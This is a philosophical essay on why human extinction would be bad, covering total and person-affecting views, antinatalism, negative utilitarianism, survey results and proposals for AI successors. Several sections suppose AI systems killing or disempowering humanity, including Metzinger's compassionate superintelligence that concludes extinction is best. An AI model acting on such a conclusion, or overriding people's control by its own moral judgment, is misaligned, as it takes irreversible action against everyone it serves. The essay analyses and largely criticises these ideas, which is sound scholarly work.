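On the total view, every life worth living makes the world better, so the lives that extinction would prevent are a loss. The view also implies that a world of two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a world of ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each. The larger population has twice the total wellbeing, two trillion units instead of one trillion. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion and could not accept it.

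Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion can still think extinction would be a terrible loss. They could hold, for example, that extra people add value only up to some limit in any period. If the limit is ten billion people per century, it makes no difference whether a century contains 11 billion lives or 20 quintillion. Estimates that depend on filling the Solar System with people then lose nearly all their importance, but the length of the future still matters because every additional century adds value.

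Parfit rejects this compromise too. He thinks nobody can plausibly put a limit on how bad it is for more and more people to suffer. In his example, nearly everyone in an enormous population flourishes, but one person in ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If all these people live in the same century, the compromise implies that the outcome is very bad, because the value of the good lives reaches its limit while the badness of the suffering keeps growing. If the same lives are spread over many centuries, it implies that the outcome is very good. Parfit calls this the Absurd Conclusion. He admits in the book that he has not found a theory that avoids both conclusions.

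Another alternative sets a level of wellbeing, perhaps well above zero, that a life must exceed before adding it improves the world. The philosopher John Broome thinks there is such a level but doesn't claim to know where it is. If it were 2, Sagan's 500 trillion future lives would be an immense gain if their wellbeing averaged 3, but an immense loss if it averaged 1. Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) points out that Broome is therefore inclined to believe extinction would be bad but stops short of endorsing that view.

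People with a person-affecting view, such as Narveson, think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so they reject the whole calculation. Ordinary attitudes to having children seem to support them. In a later paper, Parfit describes Sarah, who knows that any child she has will die of a disease at 40 but will probably have a life well worth living. Most people think Sarah may have a child. They don't think she must first work out whether the child would make the world better, and few would criticise her for deciding not to have one.

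Most people do, however, share Narveson's belief that it is wrong to create a child who is bound to be miserable. The procreation asymmetry is the view that a child's future suffering is a reason not to create her, but her future happiness is no reason to create her. It is hard to justify, since it isn't obvious why only the suffering should count. The asymmetry also leads uncomfortably close to a pro-extinction view. If one life in a billion were miserable, Sagan's future would contain 500,000 miserable lives. Someone who counted these against the future, and the happy lives neither for nor against it, would have to prefer that none of them existed.

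Parfit's other example is a problem for the person-affecting view itself. If Clare conceives now, her child will have the same disease, but if she waits, she will have a different child who doesn't have it. Most people think she should wait. Yet if she doesn't, her child can't complain that waiting would have been better for them, because if she had waited, that child would never have existed. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem.

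The non-identity problem arises for governments as well as parents. A major energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after a few centuries hardly anyone alive would have been born under a different policy. Suppose the policy eventually causes a disaster that kills thousands of these people. If their lives were worth living until then, the policy was worse for none of them. Parfit thought there must be some moral objection to such a policy, though he could not find the principle behind it. He wrote that the officials who decide on nuclear energy should, if possible, be kept from learning that such a policy is worse for no one.

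Someone who dismisses the loss of generations that never exist because it leaves nobody worse off may also have to dismiss much of the harm to later generations. To avoid this, they need a principle for comparing the lives of different possible people. They must then explain why the same principle cannot be used to compare a future full of happy people with an empty one.

Frick thinks that wellbeing has value on the condition that somebody exists, whoever that is. Compare two outcomes for three possible people, (5, 3, Ω) and (5, Ω, 5), where the numbers are levels of wellbeing and Ω stands for a person who never exists. The second is better because the people who exist in it are better off, although they are not all the same people. This explains why Clare should wait. It also explains the asymmetry, roughly as a duty to keep promises gives people a reason not to make promises they will break,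 but no reason to make as many promises as possible.

Broome objects that if adding people is neutral, it can cancel real harm. Suppose one person exists with a wellbeing of 6, written (6, Ω), where Ω means that the second person doesn't exist. Adding a second person with a wellbeing of 1 gives (6, 1), which on this view is neither better nor worse. The outcome (5, 5) is plainly better than (6, 1), since it has more wellbeing and shares it more equally. If (5, 5) were worse than (6, Ω), then (6, 1) would be worse still, which contradicts the view that adding the second person is neutral. So (5, 5) can't be worse than (6, Ω), even though the first person's wellbeing has fallen from 6 to 5.

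Frick replies that the most plausible version of neutrality allows this. The reply is consistent, but it makes real disasters hard to rank, because almost all of them change how many people are born afterwards. Still, Frick's view is a serious alternative to the total view, and someone who accepts Frick's view cannot use the number of future people to explain why extinction would be bad.

Beard and Kaczmarek try to give moral weight to the people who would never be born, without adopting the total view. They draw on Parfit's later suggestion that coming into existence can benefit a person. If it can, someone might lose a benefit by never being born, although we could not identify who.

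### Reasons that don't depend on the number of lives

Frick argues that human extinction would be a loss because humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it produces. People value many things this way, including languages, cultures and animal species, and they try to preserve them. Someone who values tigers wants them to survive but doesn't need there to be as many as possible. Similarly, a stable population of ten million people could preserve humanity as well as ten billion could.

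Frick's argument gives people a reason to keep humanity going, but he explicitly takes no stand on how weighty that reason is or exactly what it is a reason to do. The reason favours a future in which humanity continues, though an extra million years need not make that future proportionally more valuable.

It is also unclear what has to survive. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that most people use the word simply to mean all living humans. She thinks they treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of its parts, and often build their reasons for valuing it into the definition. Suppose an AI kept 500 people in a reserve, healthy but unable to read or to govern themselves. Humanity would have survived as a biological species, but probably not as a civilisation. We can't use Frick's argument to judge how bad this would be until he says which of the two has final value.

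Some valuable things also don't need to last. Frick credits the philosopher Christine Korsgaard with the point that people can properly value a concert without wanting it to last for ever. He suggests that people savour such things, whereas they cherish things that can survive with care. Humanity seems more like a language than a concert, because nothing about it requires it to end at a particular time. But someone who thinks of human history as a performance with a proper ending will find Frick's argument less persuasive.

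Scheffler's point that people want what they value to last applies here too, because singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes would all end with humanity. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) adds philosophy, literature, sport and religion, which mean more to the people who take part in them because of their history. This reason to care about extinction would exist even if the last generation didn't know it was the last and so felt none of the despair Scheffler predicts.

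Wanting something to last doesn't prove that its end would be bad once nobody is left to want it. Scheffler's reason also depends on particular attachments, which may not extend far into the future. Someone who loves Portuguese poetry has reason to hope there will be readers of Portuguese in 300 years, but in a million years there will probably be none even if humanity flourishes. Later generations will have their own attachments, so the reason could be renewed indefinitely, but at any given time it mainly supports preserving what people value at that time.

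Parfit's second group looks forward to achievements not yet made. His favourite example was ethics without religion. He thought that many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, and that it could therefore still make great progress. The literary historian I. F. Clarke listed world peace, universal prosperity and the rule of law as humanity's unfinished business. On this view, extinction now would be like a novel ending after its first chapter. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who did not think people had a duty to produce more happiness by having children, wrote that his attitude to mankind's future was shaped by his attitude to its past.

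The argument from unfinished projects has a problem whether or not the projects can be finished. If physicists complete a theory of the universe in the year 3000, that project will no longer be a reason for humanity to survive. If science and moral progress have no final stage, humanity will leave them unfinished whenever it dies out, so the mere fact that they are unfinished is no reason to prefer dying out later. The natural reply is that each discovery has value of its own, whether or not the project is ever complete. That is a reason to want a longer future, but it relies on the value of the achievements, not on the badness of leaving things undone.

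The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought the main loss would be the capacity for moral responsibility. Humans are the only creatures we know of that have it, and he called them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". He concluded that we have a duty not to destroy the possibility of such life in the future. Because this duty comes before any weighing of benefits, he also thought that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, however great the possible benefit.

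A critic can object that responsibility matters only where there is somebody to have it. A doctor must look after her patients, but this doesn't mean that the world must always contain doctors. If nobody existed, nobody would be neglecting a duty. To answer this, Jonas has to say that the existence of responsible beings is itself valuable. That makes his argument look much like Frick's, with a clearer account of what must survive. His argument requires only that responsible life remain possible, so a few thousand people would be enough. But Jonas would have reason to object to permanent disempowerment even if billions of people remained alive, because they could no longer take responsibility for what happened to the world.

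In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) prefer an argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane, who measures a thing's significance by how much it contributes to the value of the whole it belongs to. If there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth may be the only valuable thing in the universe, and its extinction might end all value. Kahane adds that humans and what they can do are much more valuable than other animals, so most of this cosmic significance belongs to us.

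The extra assumption about animals is necessary because an AI or a pathogen could kill every human and leave other sentient creatures, such as dormice, alive. We also don't know whether there is life elsewhere in the universe. But the more basic problem is that a thing doesn't become more valuable by making up a larger share of the total. Suppose life on Earth has a value of 10. If there is no life elsewhere, it provides all the value in the universe, and if there are 999 other equally valuable planets, it provides a thousandth. Either way, destroying it removes 10. To show that the loss is worse if we are alone, Kahane's supporters would have to argue that destroying the last valuable thing is worse than destroying one of many. That is plausible for the last copy of a book, but someone who simply adds up value will deny it.

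Kahane's argument also doesn't establish how long humanity needs to continue. If the value of the universe depends on how many good lives it ever contains, our being alone makes a long future even more significant. But humans may already have done enough if that value depends on whether anyone was ever there to understand the universe.

### What most people think

Parfit was right about how most people would answer his question. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the British and American public, and Oxford students, to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent, instead of Parfit's 99, to make recovery more plausible.

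Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked the absence of a catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between the two catastrophes as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third version asked participants to remember the long-term consequences. A fourth said that humanity would reach a very long future without war, crime or depression, even if it lost 80 per cent of its people. The Oxford students saw only the ordinary version and this last one. So did a group of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

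| Version of the question | British public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

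Schubert and colleagues think people normally focus on the victims, which draws attention away from the future. The results for zebras and sterility support this, but the increase for sterility was clear only in Britain. In the American sample, it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The jump for the very good future is large in every sample of the public, but it has more than one possible cause. Participants given that version read that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size" after the smaller catastrophe, whereas those given the reminder read only that recovery was possible. If participants had doubted that survivors would rebuild, this guarantee should make extinction look worse by comparison, whatever the quality of the future. In the very good future version, participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. So the experiment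 doesn't show how much of the jump came from thinking about happier lives.

Someone who answers that the first 80 per cent of deaths make the greater difference also need not hold an equivalence view. They might value future generations but expect the survivors to fail to recover, or think the future will be no better than the present. In an earlier study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

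People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful reflection might therefore bring people closer to Parfit's view. They may be right, but a correlation with test scores is weak evidence of what people would conclude after hearing the objections to the total view, and philosophers who have spent years on the question still disagree.

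A newer paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in the United States and China said extinction within 100 years would be bad, and fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Many people therefore seem to accept something like a further-loss view when they see the reasons written down, even though few show it in their answers to Parfit's question.

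Americans' views on how much priority to give extinction risk depended on the question. Asked about extinction by itself, 63 per cent of one sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked another American sample to rank eight social issues, extinction ranked, on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

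No survey could establish how bad extinction would be. A majority can overlook a consideration, and the people most devoted to preventing it may have chosen that work because they already agreed with Parfit. The experiments are evidence against the claim that Parfit's conclusion is simply common sense. They also suggest that a government seeking public support for preventing extinction would do better to describe the future humanity might have if it survives than to emphasise the number of deaths.

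### Survivors of an AI disaster

Refuges, seed stores and communities that can live without electricity can be much more important on further-loss views than you would expect from the number of people they would save at first. If the refuge for 4,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to Newberry's 100 trillion lives, someone who accepts the total view would value that chance as much as saving 100 billion lives, a thousand times as many as the protective equipment would save.

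But Parfit's comparison concerned nuclear war, and the chance of recovery could be lower with AI. Missiles can't pursue survivors after they explode, but a hostile AI might still be running. Even if it spared the people in the refuge, it might never let them rebuild. In that case *p* is close to zero, and most of the future is lost when people lose control, whether one per cent of them survive or none. Survivors would therefore need a way to disable the AI or stay permanently out of its reach, as well as food and shelter.

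What else survivors in a refuge would need depends on why extinction is bad. On the total view, the aim is a large population with good lives, so the refuge must eventually lead to one. For Frick, a small self-sustaining community might be enough. Scheffler's reason would favour putting books, musical instruments and people who can teach several languages into the refuge, and anyone who cares about unfinished science would want laboratories and records there too. For Jonas, the survivors would have to be free to make decisions that matter, and they would not have that freedom in a reserve run by an AI, even if it kept them healthy for a million years.

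## Views on which a world without humans would be better

All these reasons for helping survivors to rebuild assume that humanity's future would be worth having. People with pro-extinction views think that a world without humans would be better. They could think this without thinking that such a world would be good, just as losing a leg is better than dying of an infection but isn't good.

Most people who accept this claim think it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring about extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people only to stop having children. Exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that has called for exterminating humanity.

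If *L*, the badness of the lasting absence of humans, is far enough below zero to outweigh *D*, the badness of dying out, an AI that murdered everyone would leave the world better overall, even counting the deaths. Someone who believes this can still condemn the AI, but only by appealing to something other than the outcome, such as a right not to be killed. According to Roberts, if people must always choose the better outcome, antinatalists, who think it is wrong to have children, have to say that extinction is obligatory and survival wrong, even if future people would be happy.

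### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity became extinct as a result. His best-known argument compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
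| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing when it comes to pain, because the absence of pain is better than its presence. Existing has no corresponding advantage when it comes to pleasure, because someone who never exists doesn't miss it. Never existing is therefore better in one respect and worse in none, however pleasant the life would have been. The philosopher David Boonin tests this argument with a Lucky Child, who will experience a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. Benatar's view implies that being born harms even this child, because the 100 units of pain count against existence while the million units of pleasure give it no advantage over never existing. Most people would instead subtract the pain from the pleasure and say that the child gains 999,900 units by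 being born.

Most critics reject the bottom right-hand cell. If the absence of pain is good when nobody is there to enjoy it, why isn't the absence of pleasure bad when nobody is there to miss it? Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, answers that his table gives the best explanation of four judgements that many people share:

- People have a duty not to create miserable children, but no duty to create happy ones.
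- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having had a child who suffers. They can't regret, for a child's sake, never having had a happy one.
- People are rightly sad about suffering in distant places, but needn't be sad that no happy people live on uninhabited planets.

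The philosopher Rivka Weinberg explains the difference in duties much as Narveson did, by pointing out that failing to create a happy child harms nobody. Benatar replies that she looks only at what happens when people break these supposed duties. If a couple kept a duty to create a happy child, the child would exist and benefit. This is a good reply, and it also applies to Narveson, so he and Weinberg both need a further reason for counting the harms of creating people but not the benefits.

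Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four cells but denies that the conclusion follows. She proposes that a person's pain is bad unconditionally, but that pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time. The Lucky Child's life is then 999,900 units better than nothing by the standards that apply if he exists, but 100 units worse than nothing by the standards that apply if he never exists, because in that case the pleasure has no value. Draper sees no rational way to favour either set of standards, so she concludes that neither outcome is better and that they aren't equally good.

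Her proposal keeps the judgements that make Benatar's table attractive, without implying that one pinprick would make a wonderful life a harm. But it gives little support to people who want an enormous future population, because it doesn't imply that a happy life is better for someone than never existing.

Mogensen denies that the procreation asymmetry, on which happy lives count neither for nor against the future, favours extinction. It would favour extinction only if adding something neutral to something bad always left a bad total. In Broome's example, adding a neutral life offset the first person's loss of wellbeing, which suggests that the total need not be bad. If happy lives can also offset misery, a future with a few miserable people among many happy ones need not be worse than one with no people.

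Even if Benatar is right about every individual, he needs another step to reach his conclusion about humanity. Draper points out that Benatar ranks outcomes by how good they are for the person, not for the world. Someone who thinks that happy lives or great art make the world better, whoever benefits, can accept Benatar's whole table and still want humanity to continue.

### Dying out and being killed

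Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction", in which something kills people against their will, from a "dying-extinction", in which they stop having children and live out their lives. He thinks only the second is acceptable. This is consistent with his view that being born is always a harm, because he says that the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless it deprives somebody, and killing a woman with 50 good years ahead of her deprives her of them. His argument against starting lives therefore doesn't justify ending them, and he would condemn an AI that exterminated humanity.

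A dying-extinction could still be miserable for the last generation. Benatar therefore allows that having some children might be justified to reduce the population gradually, which he calls phased extinction. If each generation were half the size of the one before, today's eight billion people would be followed by about another eight billion in total (four billion, then two billion, and so on), and the last generation could be tiny. On Benatar's view, being born would harm each of those later people. He would have to weigh that harm against the misery of eight billion people growing old with nobody younger to look after them.

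### Suffering, animals and ecosystems

Other pro-extinction arguments start from how bad suffering is. In suffering-focused ethics, reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defends an extreme version on which there is no positive wellbeing. When he examines his own experience, he finds nothing above neutral, and even his major accomplishments have mainly brought relief. If he is right, no life contains anything positive to offset its pain. He replies to people who say they feel joy that they may be describing similar experiences in different words, and he admits that the dispute then comes down to fundamental judgements. He therefore has little that would persuade anyone who is confident that their happiness is more than relief.

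Other arguments appeal to the harm that humans do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls arguments like Benatar's asymmetry philanthropic, because they express concern for the people who would be born, and notes that he has also offered a misanthropic argument, based on this harm. Mogensen quotes the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who thought that all living things have moral status and that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" The philosopher Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably torment more.

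Knutsson reports how an agricultural economist and an animal welfare specialist rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave beef cattle 6 and 2 respectively, chickens raised for meat 3 and −8, and caged laying hens −8 and −7. These ratings are judgement calls, but chickens greatly outnumber cattle, so even a fairly generous rating for cattle does little to raise the total.

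Such figures are most obviously a reason to change farming. They support extinction only if people will go on treating animals this badly and do too little good to make up for it. Extinction might also increase animal suffering. Many wild animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, and Knutsson points out that without humans there would be room for more of these animals and nobody to help them. This reply doesn't work against people who value ecosystems for their own sake and regard predation and early death as part of a healthy ecosystem. But they also have reason to fear a hostile AI, because an AI that covered the Earth with industry would destroy forests and reefs as well as people.

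### The world-destruction objection

Strict negative utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it leaves the smallest possible total of suffering. Since the dead don't suffer, the theory seems to imply that anyone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so, even in a paradise where people suffer only occasionally, mildly and briefly. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 against his own theory, which held that some evils are too bad for any amount of good to make up for. R. N. Smart published a version in English in 1958. Many philosophers have treated the problem as a decisive reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering.

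Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism faces a parallel objection. It too would favour killing everyone if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness, or if happier beings could take our place. Invented numbers show how the theories differ:

| What happens | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
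| Someone painlessly kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone painlessly kills everyone and replaces them | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |

Negative utilitarianism favours killing everyone without replacing them, while traditional utilitarianism favours killing and replacing them. Knutsson finds killing and replacing harder to accept, because killing to prevent something bad generally seems less objectionable than killing to create something good, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. But both cases differ from killing billions of people who want to live, because the vet acts for the animal's own sake and the officer shoots the person who is causing the danger.

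Knutsson shows that a traditional utilitarian can't simply use this objection to dismiss negative utilitarianism, but not that either theory is acceptable. Someone who thinks that people have a right not to be killed can reject both. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) instead tries to revise negative utilitarianism by replacing the aim of minimising suffering with that of reducing the frustration of certain needs, including the need for autonomy. If meeting some people's needs would frustrate other people's, his theory requires a fuller ethical analysis before anyone acts, so it doesn't automatically recommend killing everyone.

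In practice, negative utilitarians have strong reasons to oppose extinction by AI. Knutsson notes that an advanced AI might spread beyond Earth in search of resources and create vast numbers of sentient beings. Releasing such a system to end suffering might therefore increase it enormously.

### A superintelligence that favours extinction

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines an AI that reaches a pro-extinction conclusion out of compassion. It reasons about morality better than people do and fully respects their values, so it isn't misaligned. It notices that people think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier, and infers that they care most about minimising suffering. It also discovers that the lives of humans and other animals almost never contain enough joy to balance their suffering. People can't see this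 because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, an evolved drive to keep living at almost any cost. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, the AI concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth.

Metzinger is not making a prediction. He admits that the premise about how much creatures suffer may be false, or that meditation, drugs or brain technology might make it false for humans. He doesn't describe what the AI does next, although he notes that antinatalists generally don't call for killing. He expects humans would declare war on the AI.

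The AI's argument has a gap, because people can think that relieving pain is more urgent than increasing joy and still think that joy counts for a great deal. But the scenario is worrying even if the argument is unsound. An AI company might gladly give its system compassion, respect for human values and a willingness to correct human bias. The company could check that each principle sounds right and still not know what the system would conclude from all of them together, especially if the system combined them with claims about human psychology that the company could not check.

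Gloor objects in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* that there is probably no uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics. If the AI infers people's values from their choices, it will never conclude that their wish to go on existing is a bias. It could instead work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but there are many ways to do this, and only some lead to antinatalism. The AI's conclusion would therefore partly reflect decisions its programmers made before it began to reason, and people should not treat that conclusion as an independent expert's verdict.

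The programmers could forbid the AI to conclude that human extinction would be better, but then it could never correct people if they were wrong about this. A safer compromise would be to let it argue for extinction but not act on it. Gloor thinks people might be willing to accept the AI's conclusion if it could persuade them by honest argument that this was what they cared about on reflection.

Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Suppose the AI is 70 per cent confident that humanity should die out. If it causes extinction and is wrong, the mistake is permanent. If it waits a century and turns out to be right, the harm is roughly 11 billion more lives at Newberry's rate, and people can still stop having children then. On his cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, a 30 per cent chance of wrongly preventing them is an expected loss of 30 trillion lives.

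This comparison assumes that a century of thought would settle the question and that people would act on the answer. If Metzinger is right about existence bias, they might never act on it. Waiting could also become irreversible if humans or their machines spread so far through space that nobody could stop them. So uncertainty is a reason to delay, but it doesn't prove that delay is always right. It is also a strong reason not to let one AI or one group decide for everyone, because a single mistake in its reasoning could then end humanity.

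### Doubt about whether the future is good

The philosopher Roger Crisp takes a less committed position. In *Pessimism about the Future*, he imagines an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. Optimists think the impact would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good, and agnostics suspend judgment. Crisp argues only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two views.

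Crisp thinks it is as reasonable to say that no amount of happiness could make up for an hour of torture by electric shock as to say that some amount could. Critics ask him to imagine a series of painful hours, from a sore hangnail to torture, each slightly worse than the last. At some point, a tiny increase in voltage would have to turn a pain that enough pleasure can outweigh into one that no amount can. Crisp replies that we know some people are bald without knowing exactly how many hairs they would need not to be. This answers the complaint that the boundary is vague, but it explains less convincingly why crossing it should make such an enormous difference.

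In a short essay, Crisp uses a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. If God offered you the chance to live through every painful and pleasant experience that will occur if life continues, would you accept? Crisp would refuse. A refusal might reflect dread of torture more than a judgement about whether the pleasure outweighs the pain, but optimists can't easily claim to judge better, because most have never been tortured and survivors often say they can't convey what it was like.

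Doubts like these weaken the argument that we should prevent extinction because the future is valuable. If the future is equally likely to contain 100 trillion lives' worth of good or of bad on balance, its expected value is zero. If the chance of the good future is 51 per cent, the expected value is two trillion lives' worth of good, so even slight optimism restores most of the argument's force. Someone who thinks the goods and evils can't be compared can't do this calculation, so the size of the future gives them no guidance.

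Risk aversion can also make extinction seem better than survival. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, points out that most efforts to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely. Suppose survival has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. One risk-averse rule starts with the worst outcome, −100, and adds the possible improvement of 200 multiplied by the square of its probability, 0.36. Survival is then worth −28, so the rule favours extinction. Pettigrew argues that morality requires us to be risk-averse, but someone appalled by this result could take it as a reason to reject such rules.

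Someone who is agnostic about the value of the future still has strong reason to stop an AI from killing the eight billion people alive now. But if she had to choose between the refuge for 4,000 people and the protective equipment for 100 million, she would have no reason to give the refuge extra weight for the descendants its occupants might have.

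## Whether AI successors would make up for the loss of humanity

An AI that displaced humanity would still be running afterwards and might make discoveries or enjoy its existence, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to carry on what humans had begun. Someone who thinks the worst part of extinction is the loss of future generations might therefore consider extinction by AI much less bad than extinction by asteroid.

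In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. An asteroid would cause both, but an AI might cause only terminal extinction. People who fear only final extinction can still say they oppose human extinction if they count machine descendants as human.

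### A plan for artificial heirs

Lavazza and Vilaça propose that people prepare such successors in case humanity can't survive. They claim that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and support this with Kahane's idea of cosmic significance. They then argue that some threats may prove unstoppable. Climate change may become impossible to reverse in time, or an incurable virus may keep spreading, and even a superintelligence might not find a vaccine. If nobody can save humanity, people should at least save part of its value by building machines that can live where humans can't. Building them would take time, so the plan suits slow disasters better than a sudden nuclear war.

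Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanity's heirs as humanoid robots that learn by imitation. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother who fears her sick daughter will die wants the robot Klara to learn to take the girl's place. A robot could study one person's voice, tastes and affections, and receive that person's memories as stories, pictures and sounds, without a brain scan. Other robots would combine average human psychology with selected traits instead of copying a particular person.

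Nobody could build billions of these robots, so someone would have to choose whom to include. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to prefer the young, whether to exclude criminals, and whether to favour artists or people who have lived through a great deal. They doubt that voters with very different religions and cultures could agree. They therefore suggest that experts train a machine-learning algorithm, under the supervision of the whole world, to choose the traits that best express human value and help the robots survive. People could vote on whether to use it.

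Using an algorithm to choose the heirs' traits is the weakest step in the plan. An algorithm can identify which traits go with cooperation or long life, but data alone can't settle whether heirs should be devout. The experts would have to build an answer into the training, and people who couldn't agree on the traits would probably not agree on the training either. Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge that data and designers can be biased, and they require the algorithm to be explainable and fair, but people also disagree about what is fair.

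Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots probably would not be conscious as humans are, so they would preserve only part of humanity's value. Even so, they think the robots could have more than instrumental value (value as a means to something else). One reason is that the robots might behave morally without moral motives. Klara, for example, gives up a component she needs in the hope that the Sun will help Josie. The robots might also bring consciousness back by restarting life from chemicals or speeding up the evolution of simple organisms.

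The hope of bringing back consciousness gives the robots only instrumental value, though possibly a lot of it. Similarly, a seed bank is valuable because of the forest it could regrow. The point about moral behaviour is more promising, but the example makes it look stronger than it is. Klara's sacrifice is moving partly because Josie is a child who can suffer. If one unconscious robot gave up a part for another, neither would feel any loss or benefit.

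A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone and also stop humanity's heirs from taking over. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a large enough network of heirs might defeat it. They add that the superintelligence might be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it, and it would incorporate much of what humanity had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother but had both good and bad descendants.

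### Replies from Erler and Glannon

In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler objects that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. Lavazza and Vilaça reply in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that people can work on both prevention and successors, much as a homeowner can prevent fires and also buy insurance. They don't want to hasten extinction, and they would rely on AI successors only if prevention failed.

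Preventing extinction and preparing AI successors are compatible aims, but they compete for money and engineers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and that successors would preserve a fifth of humanity's value. Suppose also that a given sum could either cut the risk to 9 per cent or raise the chance of having successors ready by ten percentage points. Spending it on prevention would save 1 per cent of humanity's value in expectation. Spending it on successors would save 0.2 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent of a fifth), and would do nothing for the people who died.

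Erler also doubts that the insurance would work against AI. A friendly network of machines that could protect the heirs from a hostile superintelligence could presumably protect people too. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that a superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident and leave the heirs alone. Erler replies that an insurance policy shouldn't depend on what the hostile AI decides to do, especially since the AI might want the computers the heirs would run on.

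They reply that an AI built to prevent extinction could also go wrong, so both plans need safe AI. They also object to calling an AI "rogue", because the word suggests a conscious being that has chosen to be dishonest. These points may be true, but they don't justify the plan as insurance against dangerous AI, because people who knew how to build reliably safe AI would have much less need of that insurance. The plan makes more sense as insurance against extinction by a virus.

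As for the super-successor, Erler points out that in the usual disaster scenarios, the AI is an unconscious tool pursuing a badly specified goal. There is little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir. They agree that an AI that blindly carried out orders would not preserve human value, although it might be the best kind to use for preventing extinction. This concession greatly weakens the case for a super-successor, since a machine can store human culture without caring about it.

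Erler's most important objection is about consciousness. He expects that few people would accept extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they would write a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks the plan would be much stronger if the heirs were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça still defend unconscious heirs as a way to preserve human heritage and create new conscious life, but they also suggest hybrids of electronics and lab-grown human brain tissue.

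In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) respond to two further doubts raised by the philosopher Walter Glannon. He asked whether value could emerge from such successors at all, and they again point to what the machines might do to bring back conscious life. He also asked whether machines with silicon brains would be a categorically different kind of being. In response, they cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 played games that measure trust, fairness and cooperation, and filled in a personality questionnaire. Its behaviour closely resembled that of people from many countries. This is evidence that a machine can act like us, but Glannon could accept it and still doubt that the machine shares what gives us value.

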